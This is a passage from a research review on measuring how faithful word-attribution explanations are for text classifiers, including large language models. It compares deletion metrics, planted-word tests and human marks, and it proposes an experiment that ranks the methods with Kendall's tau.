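*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to a deliberately difficult case. Its data contain no link between the labels and any word or position, so a method that consistently favours certain words or positions should also look unfaithful. The paper predicts that this will be hard to detect. That is reasonable, because if no word matters much to the classifier, removing any of them changes little, and good and bad explanations get similar deletion scores. The paper also reverses the usual definitions of the two measures, using "sufficiency" for removing the marked words and "comprehensiveness"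 for removing everything else. Copying its figures into a table like the one above without checking the formulas could therefore reverse a ranking.

There is less evidence about large language models, especially as classifiers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies infidelity, deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to six of them. But it explains generated responses instead of class labels, and it uses only seven prompts, which is too few to establish a general ranking. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* cites a 2024 study of large language models in which word scores were more faithful than explanations the models wrote when prompted, and matched human-marked reasons better. The two standards agree in that study, but it compares two very different kinds of explanation, so they might not agree on LIME and Integrated Gradients.

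### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have scored the same classifiers and explanation methods by all four standards. Zhou and Shah combined deletion tests with planted words, and Atanasova and colleagues combined deletion tests with human marks, but neither study included computed word lists.

The experiment looks feasible with existing material. The English sentiment texts that Wang and colleagues collected have marks on single words, which avoids the problems of marked phrases. A researcher could train a convolutional network, an LSTM, a BERT model and a large language model on other reviews, with words planted in some of them. She would then test each classifier on two sets of texts. On ordinary texts, she would compare the explanations with human marks and with word lists built from separate reviews. On texts with planted words, she would compare the explanations with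 those words. She would also run deletion tests on both sets to give the two a common measure.

Everything else would have to stay the same within a classifier. Each method would need one fixed baseline and one rule for turning vectors into scores, both chosen on texts outside the test. All methods would mark the same number of words, and random scores would provide a chance level for comparison. Gradient length and the averaged gradient should count as separate methods. To investigate the puzzle about Integrated Gradients, the researcher could also plant a word in one sentence of a joined text and score the same explanation both by sentence and by word.

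For each classifier, Kendall's tau can measure how similarly two standards rank the methods. Eight methods form 28 pairs. If the two standards order 24 pairs the same way and 4 differently, tau is (24 − 4)/28, or 0.71. Tau gives a reversal between two nearly equal methods the same weight as one between the best and the worst. The researcher should therefore retrain each classifier several times and count only differences larger than the variation between runs.

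If the standards ranked the methods alike on each classifier but the ranking changed from one classifier to the next, most of the conflicts in the table would be due to differences between the classifiers. A developer could then use whichever standard took the least work, provided she used it on her own model. If the standards disagreed on the same classifier, she would first have to decide what she wanted to learn from the explanation. The planted texts would also let the researcher check whether the methods with the best deletion scores were the ones that found the right words, which agreement alone can't show.
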